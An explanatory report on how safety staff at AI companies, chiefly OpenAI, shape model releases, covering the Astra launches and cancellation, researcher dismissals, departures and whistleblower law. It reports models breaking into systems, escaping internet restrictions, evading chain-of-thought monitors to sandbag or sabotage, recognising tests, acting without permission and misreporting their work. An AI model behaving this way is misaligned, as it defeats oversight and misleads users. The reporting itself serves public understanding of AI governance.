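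OpenAI later tested the safeguards it had been using on its public models and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in. If so, the versions its customers used were safer than the ones its own staff were testing, and some of the danger came from safety work itself. The incident still helped evaluation staff in later disputes, because a tester who warned that a model went beyond its instructions could now point to a company that OpenAI's models had broken into.

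### GPT-6 Astra: slowed in August, released in September

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI expanded its testing, tightened security and slowed the model's development while the evidence was still preliminary. With a score of 57%, Ines had to choose between "below the threshold" and "can't rule it out". OpenAI chose the second reading, which was more expensive.

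Further tests supported that choice. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Its predecessor had scored 78.5%, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*. OpenAI worried that some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra also did much better than its predecessor on that test, and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that the model had crossed the threshold.

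No safety employee is publicly known to have objected to a launch date. Staff may not have needed to, because the company's framework required stronger safeguards for a model rated Critical. They could still disagree about how much protection was enough, but leadership made the final decision.

The length of the delay is uncertain because OpenAI hadn't announced an earlier launch date. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra to a limited group of organisations on September 3, 27 days after the August announcement, and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and developers within days. The two-week training pause overlapped with the delay and affected some of Astra's training, but OpenAI attributes that pause to the Hugging Face incident. Altman said only that the company had needed "some extra time" and that the model was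 worth the wait.

Waiting also led to a more restricted product. Astra could help with secure code review and patching, but it refused to write proof-of-concept attacks, which security professionals use to show that a flaw is real. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that monitoring how the model used tools for customers had a "significant compute cost".

Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that without a pause, even more of OpenAI's researchers would leave. Several safety leaders had already left. If Freedman was right, the fear of losing scarce staff also gave executives a business reason to slow down, and it gave safety staff influence that isn't written into any framework.

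OpenAI's tests of the finished model were encouraging. Staff gave models impossible or very hard hacking tasks and left nearby security systems open to attack, to see whether the models would cheat as others had in July. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, in simulations. thezvi also points out that Astra often recognised when it was being tested, which weakens the evidence, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6.

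Another worrying finding delayed the release only briefly, if at all. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI monitors for signs of misbehaviour. When staff told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI launched the model without solving this problem, and explained that the results came mostly from tests in which it had asked the model to hide. The company had published a threshold for hacking ability, with consequences for reaching it, but apparently had nothing comparable for a model that had become harder to monitor. A tester who found that a model had become harder to monitor would therefore have had more difficulty arguing for a delay than one who found that it had reached the hacking threshold.

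### GPT-6.1 Astra: cancelled the day before the conference

OpenAI planned to release an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. On September 28, a day before its annual developer conference, it confirmed that it had dropped the plan. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained it on the record.

NDTV Profit reports that the model was less prone to "model laziness", or giving up when a task got hard. Customers would have welcomed that, but the model sometimes carried on without permission, tried to use outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, which adds that the Journal didn't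 identify them.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." For example, if training rewards a model for persisting until it finishes difficult tasks, the model may learn to work harder, but it may also learn to ignore a restriction or overstate its success. Capability staff could reasonably see the result as progress while evaluation staff see it as a step back.

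It still isn't clear who first objected or who made the decision. Customers never received GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. They got its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, so they waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new version of OpenAI's strongest model, depending on the planned October date. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further reinforcement learning, according to Asianet Newsable, so it didn't lose the whole investment.

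### Why did OpenAI hold it back?

The obvious explanation for the cancellation is that the company's safety staff were effective. Jain gave specific reasons, citing faults that evaluation staff look for. The company had promised in 2025 to let behaviour of this kind block a launch, and by September 2026 it also required models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before its own employees could use them. The cancellation is hard to dismiss as a publicity stunt, because announcing that a model deceives people is poor advertising, unlike announcing that it is dangerously good at hacking.

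Customers would also have disliked these faults. A company that uses an AI agent to change its software needs to know what the agent has changed, and an agent that misreports its work can waste more time than it saves. Product staff may therefore have wanted the same fix as safety staff. Developers' reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra in November suggest that they care about this. *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, describes complaints that the model gave unreliable results and communicated poorly, despite its excellent test scores. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who is usually patient with new models, called the model very unstable and strange.

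But customer dislike can't fully explain the decision, because customers would also have liked a model that gave up less often. Some would have accepted an agent that occasionally exceeded its instructions if it finished more work. The most serious harm might have been to people other than the customer, as it had been with Hugging Face, and customer ratings wouldn't show that.

Outside scrutiny made the release riskier for OpenAI. A Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on rogue AI agents for that week. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had sued OpenAI in June and was asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. A different model had escaped its internet restrictions on September 20 and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the training run, according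 to Mint. Altman had just endorsed calls for a slower pace. If OpenAI had released a model that its own tests had found more deceptive than the last one, and that model had then caused an accident, the test results would have been very damaging in court.

Scrutiny alone does not explain the cancellation, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which also faced intense scrutiny before its launch. But scrutiny probably made the test results matter more. With less of it, the same scores might have led to a shorter discussion.

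The cancellation also hurt OpenAI less than the timing suggests, because the company had plenty to announce at the conference without GPT-6.1 Astra. It launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which came close to GPT-6 Astra's performance at a fifth of the price per token, as Mynavi News' *OpenAI「GPT-6.1 Sol」発表、Astraに迫る性能 標準API料金は5分の1* (2026) reports. On one test of software development, Sol matched Astra's score for about a fifth of the cost. Altman said that customers had been asking for a faster and cheaper Astra. OpenAI also announced a much faster version of GPT-6 Astra and a $500-a-month subscription. Its *Deployment safety* page lists further updates to the smaller GPT-6 models in October.

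According to OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Sol was better than GPT-6 Sol at respecting explicit limits and at admitting when a search tool wasn't working. It went on sale in the same week that OpenAI cancelled a model that did worse on this kind of behaviour. The release is also evidence that the company hadn't simply decided to stop launching models while under public scrutiny.

The cancellation is weak evidence that safety staff can win when their advice would really hurt the business, because an executive who cared only about money could have made the same decision. To use invented figures, suppose GPT-6 Astra earned $100 million a week and the new version would have added 5%. Holding that version back until November 17 would have cost between about $12 million and $34 million. If releasing it carried even a 1% chance of an accident that would cost OpenAI $5 billion, the expected loss would have been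 $50 million.

It is better evidence that their tests influenced the decision. In the same example, an executive who didn't know about the deception would have seen only a more persistent model and another 5% in sales. The most likely explanation is that evaluation staff found a serious fault, recent accidents made it dangerous to ignore, and the company could afford to wait because it had the other GPT-6 models. An account from inside the company could change that assessment, particularly if it showed that executives had first wanted to launch and then backed down.

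### What OpenAI released instead

If OpenAI had applied a fixed standard, GPT-6.2 Astra should have been clearly better on the faults that stopped GPT-6.1's launch. The public evidence for such an improvement is mixed. In the safety report quoted by thezvi, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That resembles one of the two faults Jain described in September, though leaving out an obstacle may be much less serious than misstating what the model did.

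GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. Staff found that the model had become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests, so they adjusted when it should refuse. thezvi says this partly reduced the problem. OpenAI also limited the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals to a smaller group of approved users. Evaluation staff therefore affected what OpenAI sold, even though they didn't stop the launch.

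OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra mainly with GPT-6 Astra, the last version that customers had used. That comparison is reasonable for customers, but it doesn't show outsiders how much the model improved on the cancelled GPT-6.1. There is also no public score for the "bar" that Jain mentioned. GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, and GPT-6.2 did worse in at least one respect. OpenAI may have judged the second decline to be small, or it may have become more tolerant of declines.

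OpenAI had stronger reasons to launch by November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and released the model days before Anthropic's stock market debut. Anthropic had launched Fable 5.2 a week earlier. OpenAI had not improved its top commercial model since early September, and a second cancellation would have looked much worse than the first.

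More training during those seven weeks probably improved the model. OpenAI says the model's alignment was about level with GPT-6 Astra's on most tests, while Jain had said that GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on how it reported its work to users. But thezvi argues that level scores amount to falling behind, because newer models are more capable and better at recognising tests. OpenAI would need to publish all three models' scores on the same tests to settle whether the standard had changed.

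### Judging from the cases that become public

The GPT-4o update was released, and the other three models were restricted, slowed or cancelled. We can't tell from these four disputes how often safety concerns prevail. Even if the disputes had been picked at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 19% and 99%. They weren't picked at random, because outsiders hear about a dispute only if a company announces it, somebody leaks it, or the model fails in public.

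Companies have good reasons to announce that they held a model back but few to announce that they overruled a tester, who usually can't reveal it without risking their job. If testers' objections succeeded in three-quarters of the public cases, the true success rate depends on how likely each outcome is to become public. If successful and unsuccessful objections are equally likely to become public, the true rate is 75%. If successful ones are ten times as likely to, it is 23%. If unsuccessful ones are five times as likely to, perhaps because angry staff talk to reporters, it is 94%. Nobody outside the companies knows which of these assumptions is closest.

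Successful objections sometimes stay private. The public doesn't know which releases Kolter's committee asked OpenAI to delay. Business Today reports that Anthropic delayed the first phase of training for a recent model to improve security, a delay that became public in a story about employees' fears about unreleased models. Some of those employees worried that executives might put commercial interests ahead of safety. Their worry is evidence of how they see the pressure, but not of how often executives have overruled them.

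Unsuccessful objections are probably even harder to see. The public learned that some GPT-4o testers had been uneasy because users noticed the model's flattery almost at once and OpenAI chose to explain itself in unusual detail. If the fault had been rare or hard to recognise, the update might have stayed in use and the testers' doubts might never have become public. Objections leave even less trace when staff don't raise them because they expect to lose, since there is then no dispute to report.

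| Model | How long the company held it back | What it could sell meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Not at all | The previous version of GPT-4o |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About two months until a model of its class went on general release | Older Claude models, with Mythos Preview for selected organisations |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27 days from the first announcement; original date unknown | GPT-5.6 Sol |
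| GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released; successor arrived 50 days after the cancellation | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and smaller models |

The cases show that a bad test result can stop a flagship launch at a company in a close race, even on the eve of its biggest developer event. They also suggest that measured results are more persuasive than unquantified unease. In 2025, favourable user ratings outweighed concerns that had no number attached. Hacking scores tied to a published threshold slowed one model's launch in 2026, and measured deception stopped another's after an accident had made the danger vivid.

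In each case the company had something else to sell, and whenever it held a model back, customers got that model or a similar one within about two months. By Ines's earlier calculation, short delays like these lower the share price by perhaps 1%. She faced a far larger loss when her result threatened a whole product line. No company faced that in these four disputes, so they don't show what one would do.

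## What happens to staff who slow a release, and what protects them?

The $5,000 career cost of speaking up in Ines's calculation is a guess. Outsiders can't replace it with a real figure because AI companies publish almost nothing about promotions, bonuses or turnover by team. The available evidence comes from job advertisements, interviews, and the few dismissals and resignations that the press reports.

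### Hiring, pay and recognition

Axios reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's interviewers asked job candidates about safety trade-offs that could cost the company revenue. Some applicants remembered a version in which the shares crashed. One wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, that they had admitted they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer hadn't seemed to like the answer. Two former employees said the question had not always been part of the hiring process.

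The question seems to be part of a general culture interview, so Anthropic presumably asks it of capability and product candidates too. The answers may help Anthropic find people who would mind a costly delay less, or Anthropic may just be finding people who can guess the expected answer.

According to the same report, Anthropic doesn't negotiate pay. A safety researcher there therefore can't be paid less than a capability researcher just because only the capability researcher had a rival offer to bargain with, though the company still sets the pay for each job.

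Job advertisements are a poor guide to differences in total pay. California makes employers state a salary range, but the range can leave out equity, which may be most of the pay, so two jobs advertised at the same salary can pay very different amounts. The salary alone can be high in senior safety jobs. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, to lead its work on catastrophic risks, at $555,000 a year plus equity.

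The pay gap between testers and capability researchers is probably widest at the top. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, writes that competition for hires in 2025 drove pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. She doesn't break these packages down by field, but the companies were bidding mostly for people who could make models more capable. An ordinary tester may earn about as much as an ordinary capability researcher but have a much smaller chance of making a fortune.

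Some senior safety jobs have also changed hands quickly. OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in late 2023. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that the company moved the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning in July 2024, and that his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the job in spring 2025 for hands-on work on healthcare applications. Neither held the post for a full year. But turnover is high in commercial jobs too. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, announced in August 2026 that she was leaving after eight months.

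Mądry and Candela both stayed at OpenAI, so working in safety evidently doesn't rule out research or product work later. That makes a safety job less risky to take, but it also creates subtler pressure, because a tester who hopes to join a capability team next year has a reason not to annoy that team now.

Recognition is harder to measure than pay. In September 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI, published video interviews with current and former AI company staff on the website frominside.ai. The interviews include the claim that companies celebrate the people who build models more than the people who urge caution. This is plausible, because a launch gives staff a specific day to celebrate, as GPT-4o's did, while holding a model back does not.

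Palisade warns against treating its interviewees as typical. It approached people through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to accept, and safety staff are over-represented, as SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports. Palisade had published 12 of its 22 interviews, and only one of those 12 people had worked at Anthropic. The interviews are decent evidence that some safety staff feel undervalued, but plenty of capability staff may feel the same. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, has been surveying employees of six AI companies about how they raise concerns. If enough people from different teams answer, we could learn more from its report than from another dozen interviews.

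### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, who was on its safety team, and Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on alignment. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account of what led to the dismissals.

The three had been arguing inside the company about how future models should reason. Some AI company staff were discussing designs that could reason for longer while writing out less of the chain of thought that companies monitor. Ryan Greenblatt, who was Redwood Research's chief scientist at the time, spent part of the summer writing a proposal that AI companies should stay away from these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues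 had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI gave him permission to talk to Greenblatt about it.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. The two communicated through OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak complained internally that METR might not get enough access. Amelia Glaese, who oversees safety and research, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

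On September 1, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". OpenAI began a leak investigation, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found Signal chats with disappearing messages on some of the phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters, and all three researchers deny giving any to anyone outside OpenAI.

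OpenAI says it fired the three researchers for violating "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its research leaders wrote on October 9 that the investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement. The company has also cited a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, but it has published no details and says it generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman said OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, and that Signal wasn't the only reason for the firings.

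The three researchers say they were given different explanations. Korbak says a manager told him, with nothing in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says he heard that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove her access, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes this explanation harder to follow.

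Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. Balesni at first wrote that the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, as Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports. He later said that part of him hoped it was only a badly run investigation by tired and suspicious people. Outsiders can't choose between these accounts because they don't know what information was at issue, which rule each person is supposed to have broken, or who talked to The Information.

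They also don't know how OpenAI would have treated a capability researcher who used disappearing messages with somebody outside the company, which matters most for judging whether safety staff face special risks. OpenAI had dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Even a policy that OpenAI applies equally to all staff could catch safety staff more often, because their work gives them more reasons to talk to outsiders.

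Colleagues have to guess what the dismissals mean for themselves, whatever the reason for them. Suppose half of Ines's $2 million in shares has yet to vest, and she now thinks talking frankly to an outside evaluator adds a 2% chance of losing her job. That adds $20,000 to her career cost. Backing a short delay would then cost her about $22,000 on balance, up from $2,000, and she would have slightly more to lose than Paul. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties and to raise concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear would be a reasonable response to a dismissal the company won't explain.

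In their letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the researchers asked the company to keep working with outside organisations. Korbak had worried that the company would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened so far. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors.

### Who left, and what they said

Most safety staff who leave do so by choice, and their reasons vary widely. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter. He wrote that the world was in peril from connected crises, including AI. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was, for himself and for the organisation, to let values govern actions, and that the organisation constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He planned to study poetry. He didn't mention a particular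 model or decision, so the letter is evidence that he felt pressure but not that anyone overruled him.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same month and wrote in The New York Times that she objected to how the company was introducing advertising in ChatGPT, though not to advertising itself. People had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and religious beliefs, and she feared that advertising would give OpenAI a growing reason to exploit what it knew and to weaken its own rules. Her complaint was directly about commercial pressure, but she had helped shape how OpenAI built and priced its models, so she isn't a clear example of safety staff.

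Several of OpenAI's safety leaders left that summer. Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist and former head of mission alignment, left after nearly nine years. He gave no single reason, but said he had been considering it for a while and thought he could now pursue the company's mission from outside. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left after safety was merged with research, and he stated no disagreement over safety, according to The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* (2026). Chloé Bakalar, the company's only dedicated ethicist, left without a public announcement after less than a year, and OpenAI had no replacement ready. The company says ethics work is part of several teams' jobs. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams and chaired the Safety Advisory Group, also left in July.

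Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's strongest models were going through a messy reorganisation. People in any field often leave after a reorganisation.

Senior staff were leaving other parts of OpenAI as well. Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va* (2026) lists Dresser, former chief operating officer Brad Lightcap and marketing chief Kate Rouch among the year's departures. Fidji Simo, who had run the applications business, became a part-time adviser because of her health. Kevin Weil, Bill Peebles and Srinivas Narayanan resigned from senior research and product jobs in April. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI sees executive departures amid enterprise pivot, pullback from ‘side quests’* (2026), OpenAI was closing or absorbing projects that Weil and Peebles had led, and Narayanan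 reportedly wanted more time with his family.

Four of the leaders who left worked in safety and ethics, and seven worked elsewhere. These counts don't show which group left at a higher rate, because OpenAI doesn't publish how many leaders each group had. If it had 10 safety leaders and 70 others at that level, it lost 40% of its safety leaders and 10% of the others. If it had only 15 others, it lost 47% of them, a higher rate than among safety leaders.

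Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the number of staff working on the safety of human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 within several months. Even if everyone else at OpenAI had a 30% chance of leaving over that period, which would be very high for most companies, a team of 30 with the same chance would lose 14 or more people only about 4% of the time. So if his figure is right, something was probably driving safety staff out faster than their colleagues.

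The calculation leaves out how staff influence each other's decisions. When a respected leader leaves, several others may follow at once. Kokotajlo suspected that many of those who left shared his view that OpenAI was close to building human-level AI and not ready to handle it. He also described a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about the risks.

Even a properly measured difference in turnover wouldn't prove that commercial pressure caused it. Safety staff might leave more often because they find the technology more frightening, because nonprofits want to hire them, or because a share sale has made them rich enough that they no longer need the salary. They might also leave less often if they think someone worse would replace them. One Google DeepMind researcher told Palisade that he would quit if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks.

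### People the companies can't easily replace

If an executive sidelines a tester, other staff might leave too. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that public criticism works partly because AI companies are scared that their staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire people. An OpenAI investor similarly told Curi that chief executives have to put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep top researchers.

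Curi describes several cases in which staff seem to have changed a company's course. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Researchers and other employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to supporting some of it, including a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI's spokesperson said that its policy positions ultimately follow from how fast its technology is advancing. Executives also had political reasons for the shift, because by then they expected some regulation anyway and wanted to influence the details.

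These disputes were about politics, and they don't show that a tester can delay a launch. The people who make models better also have most of the bargaining power. A company that loses a star capability researcher may fall behind its rivals, while a tester's departure might even speed up the next release. Safety staff are probably strongest when capability staff agree with them, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic in September.

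Safety staff can at least find work elsewhere. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led alignment work, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and then to Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Lilian Weng, another safety leader, also joined Murati's company. METR has since hired Greenblatt. A tester with options like these risks less by refusing to back down, though a rival company will have its own launch schedule, and a nonprofit will rarely match the value of a company's shares.

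Many employees have also criticised their companies in public while still working there. After Coxon resigned, several Anthropic colleagues endorsed his concerns. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone, according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. Their remarks were about the whole industry. Warning that AI could end the world may be safer for an employee than saying a particular launch should wait, because objecting to a launch accuses a specific manager of a mistake.

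People are warier of speaking openly about what happens inside the companies. Wright (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* that the November 24 Axios report on employees' fears about unreleased models relied on more than two dozen interviews with anonymous sources. Those sources may have stayed anonymous out of fear, or because they had promised to keep their companies' secrets.

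### Acting together

A company can fire one tester who objects to a release much more easily than it can fire 500. Staff who act together therefore lower the risk to each person and make it harder for an executive to dismiss the concern as one employee's preoccupation.

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to let staff warn the public about risks without retaliation. They argued that many of the dangers of AI involved no illegal conduct, which is what ordinary whistleblower laws deal with. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a board committee on safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

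More than 1,000 employees of AI companies, including Jasmine Wang, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 28, 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow the automated development of AI, so that safety research could keep up. By September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for a slower pace, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had agreed with him.

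The letter probably made such statements easier, but the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation had also raised the pressure on executives. Signing was also fairly safe, because the letter was addressed to the government and, as Axios reported, the leading companies had adopted the language of pacing and put their names to it by August. Signing a letter that the chief executive supports is much less risky for an employee than refusing to approve a launch.

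The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff aims to win stronger safeguards and to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it the week Coxon resigned. She suggested that people thinking about leaving should also ask how they could use their leverage by staying. That question is sensible given the figures for Ines, since resigning would cost her far more than staying to argue.

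The same report in The Irish Times describes staff urging top executives to pause development, and conversations in private chats and at dinners across several companies. Two people told the newspaper that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed together to pause. Workers can press their own employer without raising that problem. None of these groups is known to have stopped a particular release, and a coalition of volunteers would struggle to judge one, because most members wouldn't have seen the test results and those who had couldn't lawfully share them.

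### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, includes whistleblower rules for the companies that train the largest models. They protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which would include Ines but almost certainly not Paul, nor most capability staff. An older California law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the government, or to someone at the company with the power to deal with it.

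To be protected by SB 53, Ines needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model doing something the law lists, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

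The other ground is a breach of SB 53 itself. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee can report that the company has skipped a step it promised to take. Her protection therefore depends partly on how much the company has promised, because a vague framework gives her few possible breaches to report.

She also has to report to the right person. SB 53 covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. Journalists, outside evaluators and the public aren't on the list. The table applies these rules to Ines.

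| What Ines does | Does SB 53 probably protect her? |
|---|---|
| Asks her manager for three more weeks of testing, without alleging a breach or a specific danger | No |
| Tells her manager that the model can help amateurs make a biological weapon and that the safeguards don't work | Yes |
| Tells the attorney general that the company skipped a test its published framework requires | Yes |
| Gives the same evidence to a journalist | No |
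| Gives it to an outside evaluator | No |

The law therefore doesn't protect staff in an ordinary dispute over a launch date. Her biology result, which puts the chance that the model is over the threshold at 27%, is a less clear case, because the law is less than a year old and courts have had little time to decide how probable a danger must be to count as substantial. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users would have been an even harder case, because any harm was spread over many separate conversations and the law requires a single incident.

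If a company punishes a covered employee, she has to show only that her report was a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons. That helps an employee whose employer gives a vague explanation. The three OpenAI researchers' warnings to managers might count if they described a specific enough danger, but conversations with METR or Greenblatt went through a channel that the law doesn't mention.

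Large developers must also give covered staff an anonymous way to report internally. Developers must give the person who files a report monthly updates on any investigation, and tell senior officers and directors about the reports at least once a quarter. A tester whose manager wants to suppress a result can therefore get it to the board anonymously, although in a small team her colleagues may guess who reported it.

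Now that Anthropic has listed its shares, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects its employees if they report suspected shareholder fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. If the company told investors that a model was safe while its own tests suggested otherwise, a tester who reported this might have a stronger legal claim for exposing fraud than for warning of a danger to the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also pay informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in a successful case with penalties above $1 million.

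European law is broader in one important respect, because since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, including reports by contractors and former staff. It can also protect someone who goes public, such as when the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. But it still requires a suspected breach, so it would not help an employee who only wanted three more weeks before a release.

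Legal protection for staff in the US could shrink. Wiblin criticises a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated privately, which would have barred states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, undergo independent evaluation or report incidents. He doesn't discuss whistleblowers, but the bill would fairly clearly have affected them. Even if SB 53's ban on retaliation had survived, employees could not have reported breaches of state duties that no longer existed. After heavy criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws.

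## How do team structure and company culture change the pressure?

Ines can ask for three more weeks without needing legal protection if her manager has no launch date to meet. Whether she has such a manager depends on where the company puts its safety staff. It can keep them in a separate team, place them inside the teams that train and sell models, or run a central team that lends people to those teams.

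If Ines works in a separate team, nobody gives her a worse review for delaying Paul's launch. But she hears about changes to a model late, and she has little to offer the people she needs to persuade. Her team also has to compete for computing power with groups that can show they bring in revenue.

If she worked inside Paul's team, she would see the model every day, could run tests on the team's machines, and could often get a fault fixed by talking to the person at the next desk. But she would also report to Paul's manager. In the earlier example, backing a short delay cost her a net $2,000. If her career cost rose from $5,000 to Paul's $20,000, backing the same delay would cost her a net $17,000.

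As a compromise, Ines could belong to a central team and work alongside Paul for several months, while a safety manager writes her performance review and controls her computing budget. She would know the model less well than a permanent member of Paul's team, and the arrangement depends on the safety manager having enough standing to defend the budget.

A danger can change a decision only if safety staff learn of it, report it frankly and persuade the decision-maker. Multiplying the chances of these three steps gives a rough comparison. The figures are invented, and the second figure for frank reporting applies when the finding would end a product line.

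| Arrangement | Learn of it | Report it frankly | Persuade | Result for an ordinary fault | Result for a finding that would end a product line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate team | 50% | 90% or 80% | 20% | 9% | 8% |
| Inside product and training teams | 90% | 60% or 10% | 40% | 22% | 4% |
| Central team | 70% | 80% or 60% | 30% | 17% | 13% |

Staff inside a product team do best with ordinary faults and worst with the most serious ones, because they can report a small problem at little risk but might lose their jobs if they report a fatal one. The separate team's main weakness is in persuading others, which a powerful leader could fix. If its chance of persuading them doubled to 40%, it would succeed with 16% of the most serious findings, more than either alternative.

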